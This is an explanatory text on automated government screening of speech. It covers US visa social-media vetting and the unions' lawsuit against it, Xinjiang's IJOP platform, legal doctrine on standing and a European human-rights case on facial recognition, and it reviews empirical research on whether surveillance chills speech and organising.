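An employer can make some changes without a list and with little loss of security. It can delete any model that targets whistleblowing and exclude messages to regulators, inspectors general and lawyers from scoring, since thieves rarely send stolen designs to regulators. It can also stop using poor reviews and demotions as triggers, at least for people whose managers are the subject of a complaint. That would protect the employee whose manager retaliated with a bad review. The mechanic's searches and copying would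 still expose her, because a security team that ignored such activity would also miss thieves.

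## How do governments screen speech automatically, and can the people screened go to court?

Since early 2025, US officials have openly searched foreigners' social media for opinions, whereas an employer whose software flags a whistleblower is usually looking for something else, such as theft. The officials check foreigners who live lawfully in the country, and a student can lose her visa, or a permanent resident his green card, over what they find. The State Department has asked most visa applicants for their social media account names since 2019. It and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now check more people, for more kinds of opinion, and continue after those people have arrived.

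The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers sued over this screening in October 2025. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, represents the three unions. EFF's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) is the most detailed public account of the system. It presents only the unions' side and relies heavily on news reports, but it also cites government cables, press releases and officials' posts.

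### From a post to an arrest

Suppose a doctoral student on a student visa, who belongs to the UAW, posts that the United States should stop arming Israel. According to the unions, a DHS analyst finds the post with the help of automated tools, or a State Department official finds it in a separate search. DHS sends some of its analysts' reports to the State Department, where officials can revoke her visa. They can also determine that her presence might seriously harm US foreign policy, a finding that can be used against permanent residents too. Either decision lets DHS arrest and detain her and begin deportation proceedings.

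The US government may also screen people when they fill in immigration forms. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told consulates to refer certain student and exchange applicants for a "mandatory social media check". The State Department tested a stricter version on people travelling to Harvard in May, extended it to all student and exchange applicants in June, and added H-1B skilled workers and their families in December. People who already live in the United States often need a new visa to return from abroad, so a visit home can trigger a check. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*, the unions in that case also object that these applicants must make their profiles public and that refusing counts against them. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the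 part of DHS that handles green cards, work permits and citizenship, also runs its own checks.

The opinions that count against people include, according to the unions' list, criticism of the United States or the Trump administration, support for Palestinians, calls for an arms embargo on Israel, and remarks that make light of the killing of Charlie Kirk. The unions base this list on official statements. In October 2025 the State Department revoked six foreigners' visas over what they had said about Kirk, and posted examples on X.

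USCIS has come closest to turning opinions into a scoring rule. The unions cite a New York Times report on instructions for officers to treat a history of supporting antisemitic or anti-American views as "overwhelmingly negative" in green-card decisions. Examples in the instructions include a post that reads "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" and a map of Israel with the country's name crossed out and replaced with "Palestine".

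The unions call this viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the government treats speech worse because of the opinion it expresses. A rule that penalises criticism of Israel but not praise of it would be viewpoint discrimination, unlike a ban on all threats of violence. Congress has made endorsing terrorism a ground for refusing entry, so officials who apply that law have to read some of what applicants say. But it is hard to see how the law covers a call for an arms embargo, and the unions allege that officials stretch the word "terrorism" to include such views.

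### What officials have confirmed

The unions say two departments jointly run a single programme to silence people. Officials have confirmed many of its alleged parts, but not that they form a single programme with that purpose.

| Subject | Confirmed by officials or official documents | Alleged by the unions or reported in the press |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Mandatory checks on several classes of visa applicant, and continued vetting of visa holders after they arrive | Surveillance of every visa holder's online speech for disfavoured opinions |
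| Software | ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, wanted Penlink's tools in order to find patterns and link people in online data | AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of students' accounts |
| Opinions | USCIS considers antisemitic activity and "anti-Americanism" when it decides applications | Officers treat particular posts about Israel as overwhelmingly negative |
| Consequences | Visa revocations over remarks about Charlie Kirk | A coordinated plan to frighten others into silence |

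There is less evidence of AI use than the lawsuit's emphasis on it suggests. The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" initiative is named in a February 2025 cable, but the claim that it includes AI-assisted reviews comes from the news site Axios. The cable's full title refers to "timely processing of visa systems messages", which sounds more like acting quickly on alerts than using software to read students' posts, though the initiative could involve both.

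The unions' footnotes also cite reports on products from Babel Street, Palantir and Fivecast, whose software DHS has used to detect "sentiment and emotion". These reports show what the government could do, but not which product, if any, picked out a particular student.

Data fusion is easier to document. ICE justified buying Penlink's tools without competitive bidding partly by saying they could find connections that manual searches would miss. The Associated Press reported in August 2025 that the State Department's continuing review of visa holders covers law-enforcement and immigration records as well as social media. An official reading a student's posts may therefore also see a record of her arrest at a campus sit-in, even if prosecutors dropped the charge.

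USCIS reported 12,502 individual social media checks in the 2025 fiscal year, the only official count. That is small compared with the 1.5 million foreign students and 55 million visa holders mentioned in the unions' complaint, but it covers only one agency, and an automated search of many accounts might not count as an individual check.

The two sides also disagree about the March 2025 cable. The unions say it authorises consular officers to revoke visas over disfavoured opinions. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026) responds that, under the cable, a person's posts are only a possible reason to ask further questions. Officers can't revoke a visa on mere suspicion, it says, and need specific information that the person is ineligible under the immigration statute. The quoted text supports the government's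 reading better than the unions'. However, the cable governs consular officers, and Rubio and other senior officials have their own powers to revoke visas.

### What the software adds

Automation mainly lets officials search more people. Suppose software screens 1.5 million foreign students, of whom 150 have endorsed terrorism within the meaning of the statute. If it catches 90 per cent of those 150 and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest, it will flag 135 people correctly and about 7,500 wrongly. Most of the 7,500 will be people who write about Gaza, Hamas or terrorism, including some who condemn Hamas.

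Better software would reduce these errors if the government were looking only for people who endorse terrorism. But if it is looking for critics of Israel or the United States, the correct results are a bigger problem than the errors, because a perfectly accurate system would flag every one of those critics for legal speech.

The best-documented cases did not depend on such software. At a trial in Boston in July 2025, Peter Hatch, an ICE intelligence official, testified that his office had been asked to look into more than 5,000 campus protesters. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, a privately run website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. Analysts then wrote reports on a small share of the protesters. One of the people identified this way and later arrested was Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in her university's newspaper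 urging the university to respond to the war in Gaza.

### Screening everyday life in Xinjiang

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) covers far more of people's lives. Police in Xinjiang, a western region with a large population of Uyghurs and other Muslims, use it to combine records about residents and decide whom to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' mobile app and reverse-engineered it with the German security firm Cure53.

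The app prompted officers to enter details as minor as a person's height and the colour of their car. The wider system drew on checkpoints, cameras and phone data. When the system flagged something as irregular, it sent an officer to investigate through the app, and the officer's answers went back into the system. The grounds for suspicion included using an unusual amount of electricity, avoiding the front door, rarely talking to neighbours, and collecting money for a mosque with "enthusiasm". The app also checked people's phones for 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and software for getting round censorship.

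Human Rights Watch could see the app's instructions to officers, but not every calculation on the central servers. According to a leaked government bulletin published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019, the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious" people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, or 64 per cent, to what they called education and training, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese government described the camps as vocational centres that prevented extremism.

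Few of these criteria concern anything a person says, so people can't avoid suspicion by keeping quiet. The Xinjiang system even flagged people who stopped using a smartphone. The US rule about private accounts has a similar but milder effect, because an applicant who hides her posts gives the consulate another reason to doubt her. But she can sue in an independent court if the rules on who may bring a case allow it, whereas residents of Xinjiang had no realistic way to challenge a flag and often didn't know what had caused it.

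### Why fear of surveillance is not enough to sue

A federal court in the United States will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. She must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Since *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), self-censorship alone has not been enough of an injury, so someone who stops posting only because she thinks officials are reading lacks standing.

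After the riots of the late 1960s, the US Army collected information on lawful political activity by civilians, much of it from newspapers and public meetings, and stored some of it on computers. Activists sued, arguing that the files discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court rejected the case five to four. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that a subjective "chill" can't take the place of a specific present harm or a threat of specific future harm. In earlier cases where a chill had mattered, the government had regulated people, forbidden them to do something or compelled them to act. The Army had only gathered information, and the activists could not point to anything it had done to them with the files.

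The court applied similarly strict reasoning to secret surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human-rights workers feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts, and some travelled abroad to speak in person instead. The court held, by five votes to four, that their fear depended on a chain of guesses, and that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending.

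These rules are useful because without them, anyone who disliked a government database could ask a judge to supervise it. But they also favour secrecy, since a person who can't find out whether an agency has read her posts will struggle to show that it has harmed her. The dissenting justices in *Laird* thought the activists had a real grievance against the Army and should have had the chance to prove it.

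### The unions' arguments and the government's

The government moved to dismiss the unions' case in February 2026, and again in March after the unions amended their complaint. Its main argument was that these unions could not sue. It did not ask the judge to rule that the screening was constitutional.

A union can sue on behalf of its members if at least one member would have standing to sue alone, the case is relevant to the union's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York argued that the unions failed the first two tests. According to the government's lawyers, the unions had offered survey totals and short descriptions of anonymous members, none of whom faced a credible and imminent threat. The lawyers also argued that protecting members' political speech was not relevant to the unions' purpose.

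A union can also sue over harm to itself. The unions say that some members have stopped attending organising events, withdrawn from leadership roles or stayed out of union elections because they fear for their immigration status, and that some workers have decided not to join. The government said these claims were general and lacked supporting facts. It also argued that an organisation can't gain standing to sue by choosing to spend money on a problem, because the diversion of resources must be involuntary and burden its core activities.

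In a brief published by EFF (2026), the unions set out four ways in which the programme injures their members:

- It discriminates against them because of their viewpoint.
- Officials threaten people in order to stop them speaking.
- Applicants have to disclose their accounts and open them to the public.
- Members lose speech that they have a right to hear from others.

The demand for access is probably the easiest of these to distinguish from *Laird*. A student who has to make her account public has already lost some privacy, whether or not she feels afraid. The threats also go beyond what the Army did. USCIS wrote on X that "EVERYONE should be on notice", and Rubio said of some arrests that he meant to "send a message". Officials who publicise punishments to discourage others can hardly argue that those people's fears are imaginary. The unions would have had a much weaker case if the government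 had run the same searches quietly.

The fourth injury is harder to assess. A citizen who can no longer read a colleague's posts has lost something, but so has nearly everyone else who might have read them. If that loss is enough for standing, it is hard to say who could not sue. The harm to the unions is more clearly limited, because they can point to an organiser who resigned or a committee seat that nobody would fill. But it still depends on other people's fear, and the government could fairly call it an indirect chilling effect.

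On 4 May 2026 the unions told the judge about a Supreme Court ruling issued five days earlier, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. The case arose when New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed a group of Christian pregnancy centres for documents that would identify donors. The centres wanted to challenge the demand in federal court before being forced to hand over the names, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour. The parallel is useful to the unions because both cases involve an official demand for information that may drive away an organisation's supporters. It is inexact because the subpoena went to the organisation that sued, while the State Department's demands go to individual visa applicants.

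The government's second defence would apply even to someone with an obvious injury. It relied on immigration law, which sends most disputes about deportation to immigration judges first and then to an appeals court, and limits the injunctions that trial judges can issue. Courts disagree about how far these restrictions apply to complaints about free speech. In 2025 the appeals court that covers New York refused to accept the argument at a preliminary stage in the cases of Öztürk and Mohsen Mahdawi, a Columbia student. In January 2026 the appeals court in Philadelphia accepted it against Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident whom ICE had arrested after he took part in protests at Columbia. A person who has to wait for an immigration case to finish may spend months in detention before any court considers whether the arrest was punishment for speech.

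Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the government's motion on 1 October 2026. He held that the unions had standing on behalf of their members and in their own right, and that the court had jurisdiction. Femia (2026), one of the unions' lawyers, fairly describes this as their first major ruling in the case in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, but the order did not stop any screening. A judge generally takes plausible allegations as true at this stage, so Hellerstein has not found that the programme exists as the unions describe it, or that it is unlawful. He ordered the government to file its answer by 16 October and called the parties to a conference five days later.

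If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the unions can ask for details missing from the public record, such as the search terms, the instructions given to any AI model, and the number of people whom software flagged and officials then cleared. The government will probably resist on security grounds.

### Three cases about punishment

Other plaintiffs have made more progress by challenging what officials did to people, or threatened to do, instead of the search that found them.

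The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued in March 2025 over the arrest and attempted deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics. Lawfare reported that Judge William Young, in Boston, let most of the case proceed that April. After a trial, Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as citizens. He found that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had deliberately used their deportation powers to frighten others out of similar speech. In January 2026 he gave members of the two associations some protection against retaliatory changes to their immigration status.

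*AAUP v. Rubio* produced much of what is known about the screening, including Hatch's evidence about the 5,000 names. But the case concerned the arrests and deportations, and the ruling left the State Department free to keep checking social media accounts. Two months after the ruling, the department extended its mandatory checks to H-1B workers.

*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* concerns a policy of denying visas to foreigners whom the State Department considers responsible for censoring Americans. The coalition represents social media researchers, including some who work on disinformation. On 14 July 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg, in Washington, concluded that the policy discriminates against one set of views in the debate about online platforms. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, he barred the government from enforcing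 it while the case proceeds. The ruling is provisional and deals with the visa denials rather than the screening. On screening, Reuters reported in December 2025 that the department had told consulates to check H-1B applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles for work in fields such as fact-checking and content moderation. A job title on a public profile is much easier to find than an opinion in years of posts.

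*Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026) challenges two provisions of immigration law. One lets the Secretary of State make people deportable on foreign-policy grounds, and the other lets officials revoke visas. The plaintiffs, who include Stanford University's student newspaper, argue that using these powers against protected speech violates the First Amendment, and that the provisions themselves violate the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The government first tried to have the case dismissed for lack of standing, but the judge refused, finding that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged standing. The UAW's lawyers later sent Hellerstein the court's decision of 28 August 2026 as further authority on whether their own case should proceed.

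None of these trial-court rulings binds Hellerstein, but they suggest challenging the penalty or policy before the search. A plaintiff who faces deportation, or a policy that names her profession, can show an injury without proving how officials found her. But a court may cancel the penalty for a post and still let officials collect posts. The next administration could then use those files to impose a penalty that survives in court.

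### A protester on the Moscow metro

In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered both the police search for a protester and his punishment. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police monitoring the internet found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel. Officers arrested Glukhin in the metro a week after the journey. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about 280 euros, for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly (de)assembled object".

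Glukhin said that police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to locate him through the metro's cameras. He could not prove this because Russian law did not require police to record their use of the technology or to tell him about it. The judges accepted his account anyway, because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly and the government had not expressly denied it. They also considered that the state was responsible for the missing records. *Clapper* would have been a serious obstacle for an American plaintiff in the same position, at least until the arrest.

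The court found that Russia had violated Glukhin's freedom of expression by convicting him, since his protest was peaceful and caused no danger or serious disruption. Russia had also violated his right to private life by using facial recognition against him. The judges strongly doubted that Russian law limited the technology clearly enough, but they based their decision on whether its use was necessary. They considered facial recognition highly intrusive, especially when used live, so Russia needed a very strong justification. Catching someone for a minor, harmless offence was not nearly strong enough. They added that using the technology against peaceful protesters could discourage other people from protesting.

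On that last point, the chill is a reason to judge surveillance more strictly, whereas in *Laird* a chill without further harm gave the activists no case. European law can also make it easier for people to sue when they have not yet suffered any penalty. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the same court let a publisher challenge Russia's system of telephone interception without proving that anyone had listened to his calls, because the system could affect any phone user and Russian courts offered no effective way to find out or complain. A state therefore can't always defeat a case by keeping its surveillance secret.

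The court awarded Glukhin 9,800 euros in damages, but he had little prospect of collecting the money. In June 2022, Russia had passed a law barring officials from carrying out the court's judgments that became final after mid-March of that year, and in September it left the European Convention on Human Rights.

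## Does surveillance make people speak and organise less?

The judges in Nikolay Glukhin's case thought facial recognition could discourage other people from protesting, and the US unions say social media screening has already silenced some of their members. Studies using quite different methods give both claims some support, finding that at least some people read, search, post or protest less when someone may be watching. But the effects are often modest or limited to certain groups, and few of the studies cover organising at work.

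A chilling effect is hard to distinguish from other reasons people go quiet. A worker who posts less about her union this year may be afraid of her employer, but she may also be busy, or the union may have won its dispute. The best studies therefore compare otherwise similar people who differ in how much surveillance they face or know about.

### Experiments with reminders and monitors

In 2016, journalism professor Elizabeth Stoycheff published an experiment that tested whether a reminder of government surveillance changes what people are willing to say. Chance decided who received the reminder, so the groups should otherwise have been alike. Participants saw a Facebook post about US air strikes in Iraq and Syria and said whether they would be willing to comment on it, according to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects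 social media*.

Stoycheff was testing the spiral of silence, a theory that people who think their opinion is unpopular keep it to themselves, which makes it look rarer than it is and leads still more people to keep quiet. Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports this pattern among participants who supported or tolerated surveillance, who made up most of the 255. When they thought about the government watching, they were less willing to comment if they believed they were in the minority, and more willing if they believed they were in the majority. Fisher (2016) notes that the people who say they have "nothing to hide" held back minority opinions the most.

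Surveillance could therefore silence a minority without reducing the total amount of speech. Suppose 70 people support the air strikes and 30 oppose them, and half of each group would normally comment, giving 35 comments in favour and 15 against. If a reminder of surveillance encourages seven more supporters to comment and silences seven opponents, a study that counted only the total would still find 50 comments and miss the fall in opposing comments from 15 to eight.

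Stoycheff's participants only said what they would do about a fictional post, and their answers had no consequences for them. The sample is also small for a result that depends on whether people were reminded of surveillance, their attitude to it and how popular they think their opinion is. Dividing 255 people between two conditions and three attitudes leaves an average of about 42 in each combination.

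Another experiment, by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert in 2013, tested whether the risk of embarrassing exposure online makes people conform. It found a much smaller effect, and they concluded that scholars had overstated the danger. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, points out their main caveat, that participants could choose whether to risk publicity. Those who took the risk may have had little to change because they conform anyway.

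Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek compared algorithmic with human monitoring in four experiments published in 2024, with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. Some participants recalled being monitored, some came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm supposedly evaluated them, and the largest group imagined working in a call centre. People monitored by an algorithm generally felt less autonomy and criticised the monitoring more, and those asked for ideas performed worse. The call-centre participants also said they would be more likely to resist. That reaction weakened when the employer presented the algorithm as a way to help staff improve rather than to judge them.

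These results suggest that algorithmic monitoring can make people complain more, which is the opposite of a chilling effect. But complaining to a researcher is safe, and people who imagine working in a call centre don't depend on the job. The experiments also mainly compare two kinds of monitor, so they provide little evidence about whether workers under either kind speak less than unmonitored workers.

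### What informers did to East Germany

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, recruited ordinary citizens to report on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. These informers made up about 1 per cent of the population in the 1980s. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) used differences between places to estimate the lasting effect of this surveillance on civic life.

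Lichter and colleagues compared people who had lived on either side of East German district borders in 1989. Comparing all counties with many informers to all those with few could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where it expected trouble. But the Stasi's district offices had a lot of freedom in how they organised surveillance, while the central government made the laws and policies for every district. Two neighbouring counties with similar economies and identical laws could therefore have very different numbers of informers only because they were in different districts.

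They also predicted the number of informers per person in each county from the average in the rest of its district, and used only this prediction in their analysis. This removes the effect of decisions about a particular county, such as sending more informers to a town with a rebellious factory. Economists call a predictor used this way an instrument.

The outcomes come from a long-running German household survey that first covered the east in 1990. Each comparison uses about 1,600 to 1,800 observations. The table shows the effect of increasing informers per person by one standard deviation, which is more than a third of the average.

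| Outcome after reunification | Estimated change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | -0.10 |
| Intention to vote | -0.11 |
| Political engagement | -0.18 |
| Interest in politics | -0.26 |

Voting was 4.5 percentage points lower, at about 76 per cent rather than 80. The difference in political interest would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 40th percentile. Monthly income was about 84 euros lower. These effects were moderate but lasting. Interest in politics and political engagement were already lower in the first years after reunification, when the Stasi no longer existed, and remained lower into the early 2000s.

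In a simple comparison of all counties, people in places with more informers were slightly more trusting and more politically engaged. The relationship turns negative only in comparisons of neighbours across a border, so the finding depends entirely on that method. Lichter and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the Stasi placed more informers where civic life was stronger. Districts with more informers may also have been harsher in other ways, such as arresting people more readily. If so, the estimates include the effect of that harshness as well as the effect of being watched.

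### Facial recognition and protest in China

The strongest evidence on modern technology comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial-recognition software. The data included 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

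Chinese police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after local unrest, so the places with the most software are often those with the most protest. Comparing these places directly with others therefore can't show whether the software reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead used a statistical procedure to find the combinations of weather conditions that usually accompany unrest, particularly on days when people are protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather produced less unrest in places where the police already had more facial recognition.

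A one-standard-deviation increase in police software reduced the effect of the weather on the number of protests by a quarter, so favourable weather that would normally bring eight extra protests would bring six. When police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half.

Although the weather is close to random, police purchases of facial recognition are not, and a force that buys it may also be better funded or more determined to stop protests. Beraja and colleagues checked this by looking at AI bought by other parts of local government, which had no clear effect on unrest. They also found that police forces hired fewer new officers after buying the software, so extra patrols are an unlikely explanation. But the main estimate is only borderline significant with some sets of controls. The data on unrest also depend on news reports, which governments can suppress.

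A more basic limit is that protests can become less frequent without people becoming more afraid. Police who can identify faces may arrest an organiser before the next protest, or arrive earlier and break it up. Beraja and colleagues mention deterrence as one of several possible mechanisms, but their data can't distinguish people who stayed at home out of fear from people who were in custody. The study is therefore good evidence that the technology suppresses dissent, but weaker evidence of a chilling effect.

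### Searching and reading after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began reporting on mass surveillance by the NSA, using documents that Edward Snowden had taken. Public awareness of the surveillance changed that month but the surveillance did not, so researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after the news. But the news reached almost everyone at once, so they had no comparison group that hadn't heard it.

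Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, examined Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries. Raters had scored how sensitive each term was, for instance whether searching for it might get someone into trouble with the government. Searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent after the news about NSA surveillance. Tucker told Wittes (2014), in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, that she had seen several reasons to expect no change, among them that many people might not care about the news.

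The fall in searches differed by country and by type of search. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) notes that searches likely to interest the US government declined slightly in the United States but not elsewhere, and calls the claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". Priceonomics reports that Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches, such as "gender reassignment", although users abroad did.

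Google's published figures are a sample of searches, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so they don't show how many searches people gave up. Other countries are also an imperfect comparison, since foreigners were the NSA's official targets and had at least as much reason to worry as Americans.

Penney instead used raw view counts for 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose the articles from a list of terrorism keywords that DHS uses to monitor social media. People opened them more than 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014. Penney fitted a trend to the months before June 2013 and measured how far the later months departed from it.

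Views fell immediately by over 30 per cent. But the 48 articles included one on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers when Israel and Hamas fought in November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the immediate fall was just under 25 per cent, and the trend reversed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. With the article included, the trend did not change significantly, so the evidence for a lasting effect depends on removing it. Removing it is reasonable, since war explains the surges in those two months much better than surveillance does.

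The drop also has to be compared with Wikipedia as a whole, where views fell by 15 per cent at the same time before growing again. Penney subtracts that fall, which leaves about 10 percentage points. Keller quotes "almost 30 percent" in *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, which is about three times the part that surveillance might explain.

Even the 10 points may be too high. In April 2013, two months before the revelations, bombs at the Boston Marathon killed three people, and many readers probably looked up terrorism afterwards. Extra views so late in the "before" period would make the earlier trend look steeper and the later fall look larger. Penney's data count page views rather than people, so they can't show whether the fall came from many readers or only a few.

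Penney asked 415 online raters how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). He takes this as a sign that people would avoid the subjects, but it is below the scale's midpoint of 3. If the raters resemble Wikipedia's readers, most readers kept reading as before and a nervous minority caused the fall in views.

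Researchers disagree about how long the effect lasted. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identities. According to Penney, Preibusch found that people changed their behaviour immediately but that the change "faded quickly". Both results can be right, because Preibusch studied people taking steps to protect their privacy. Someone may give up on Tor after a week because it is slow and still avoid opening an article about dirty bombs.

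### What union members say they changed

The unions suing over social media screening surveyed their members about it. The survey provides some of the most direct evidence on people who face a real penalty, but it is among the weakest evidence of cause because it relies on members' own explanations of their behaviour. It asked further questions only of members who said they already knew about the monitoring, and the percentages in the lawsuit exclude the rest.

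| Union | Members who answered | Already knew of the monitoring | Changed their social media use | Share of those who knew | Share of all who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | Over 1,000 | 770 | 471 | 61% | 47% at most |
| American Federation of Teachers (AFT) | 1,655 | 1,008 | 332 | 33% | 20% |
| Communications Workers of America (CWA) | 223 | 126 | 41 | 33% | 18% |

The figures leave out people who had never heard of the monitoring. That is defensible, since those people can't have reacted to it, but it means the figures describe only members who follow the subject.

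Among UAW members, 384 had held back from posting at least once, 178 had removed posts and 122 had deleted whole accounts. But 27 made a private account public, 22 of them because they thought they could otherwise face government action.

The survey's wording was leading. It called the subject "Viewpoint-Driven Monitoring of Non-Citizens' Social Media" and defined it as government monitoring for speech that officials consider, for example, critical of the Trump administration or supportive of Palestinians. The unions have to prove, among other things, that officials do monitor people for their viewpoints. A neutral survey might have asked whether people had changed what they post before asking why.

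The unions also needed members who had suffered harm to bring the case, and members may have known that their answers could help. People who had deleted their accounts in fear had more reason to answer than people who were not worried. Little more than a thousand of the UAW's nearly one million active and retired members replied. If, among members who knew of the monitoring, those who had changed their behaviour were three times as likely to answer as the rest, the UAW's 61 per cent would correspond to about 34 per cent of all members who knew.

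The difference between citizens and noncitizens is more informative than the totals, because both groups answered the same leading questions. Among UAW members who knew of the monitoring, 84 per cent of noncitizens had changed their social media use, compared with about 50 per cent of everyone else. The corresponding AFT figures were 80 and 30 per cent, though only 54 noncitizens answered. Noncitizens are the people the government can deport, so one would expect this difference if the threat caused at least part of the change. Many of the others said they were protecting someone else. Of the 453 UAW members who said they acted out of fear for themselves or people they knew, 275 were worried about international students they knew.

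The survey provides less evidence about organising. Eighty-two AFT members, about 8 per cent of those who knew of the monitoring, had altered their union activity, and some of them had become more active. Twelve CWA members had changed or reduced theirs. EFF's complaint describes members who stayed away from rallies, left their names off union documents or decided not to serve as picket captain. One member did not report a claim for stolen wages, according to EFF's announcement of the lawsuit. These examples show that fear of the monitoring can affect protected activity at work, but not how often it does.

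An older survey offers weak evidence against a chilling effect. Keller reports that when researchers asked Muslim Americans about government monitoring, 77.2 per cent knew of no other Muslims who had changed their behaviour online. But people rarely tell others that they have decided not to search for something, so their friends may not know.

### Fear, conformity and mistrust

The usual explanation for a chilling effect is fear of punishment. On this account, people weigh what they gain by speaking against the size of the penalty and the chance of suffering it. Self-censorship should then be greatest among people with the most to lose and on subjects where officials have threatened punishment. The gap between citizens and noncitizens in the union survey fits this explanation well. So do American Google searches, which fell for terms that might interest the government but not for embarrassing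 ones.

Penney's 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, puts more weight on conformity. It argues that people who feel watched and are unsure what is safe or acceptable tend to do what they think is normal, even if nobody threatens them. Stoycheff's experiment supports this account better than the fear account. The participants who approved of surveillance presumably did not expect the government to punish them, yet they held back most when they thought they were in the minority.

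Evidence from workplaces is similar. In a survey from August and September 2013, the Pew Research Center (2014) found that people who thought their coworkers agreed with them about the Snowden story were about three times as likely to say they would join a conversation about it at work. Pew did not test the effect of surveillance, and talkative people may simply know more about what their colleagues think. But the finding suggests that a worker may keep quiet about a union because she believes she is its only supporter, even if her employer would not punish her.

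What happened on Wikipedia is harder to explain by conformity, because other readers can't see which articles someone opens. People may avoid disreputable subjects out of habit even in private, but fear of ending up on a list is the simpler explanation.

The East German results suggest that mistrust is a further cause. A worker who thinks a colleague may be an informer has reason to avoid the colleague as well as the subject. This is particularly damaging to organising because forming a union, unlike writing a post, requires other people. Mistrust may also explain why the effect outlived the Stasi. The government could dissolve the secret police within months, but people who had learned to be careful with their neighbours could not unlearn it as quickly.

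The explanations imply different remedies. If the warehouse staff in the earlier example avoid talking about pay because they fear losing shifts, a law against retaliation should help, provided they believe someone will enforce it. If each of them wrongly thinks the others are content, the law will do little, but a petition with 60 signatures might help a lot. If they suspect that one of the signatories reports to management, even the petition may not reassure them. An employer's monitoring can cause all three problems at once, so protecting workers from punishment may restore only some of the speech that monitoring suppressed.

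### When people push back

Some people respond to surveillance by speaking more. Both the UAW and the AFT heard from members who had become more involved in the union because of the government's monitoring. The unions admitted this in a lawsuit about silenced speech, which makes the rest of the survey more credible. Participants in Stoycheff's study who rejected surveillance did not show the spiral of silence, and those in Schlund and Zitek's experiments were more inclined to resist an algorithm than a human monitor.

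Whether people resist surveillance probably depends on how safe it is to resist. The galvanised union members were mostly US citizens, who can't lose a visa over a post. Schlund and Zitek's participants risked even less. The Chinese results show the opposite effect, though people there had good reason to expect that police would identify them and act.

Backlash can therefore hide a chilling effect. If ten citizens join a union rally because they are angry about the monitoring, and ten students on visas stay away because they are afraid of it, turnout will not change. A study of overall turnout would then show no effect of surveillance, just as a count of comments would in the Facebook example. But the students can no longer speak for themselves at the rally, and the union may give less attention to their problems if nobody on a visa will serve as an officer.

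### How much of this is about AI?

Most of this evidence is about surveillance in general rather than automated profiling. The Stasi relied on human informers and paper files. Stoycheff reminded people of government surveillance, not of an algorithm, and the Snowden stories were mainly about how much data the NSA collected. The unions' lawsuit emphasises AI, but the definition of monitoring in their survey did not mention it. One UAW member said they had learned from the news that the government was reportedly using AI systems, but that account is not enough to show whether the software frightened people more than human analysts would have.

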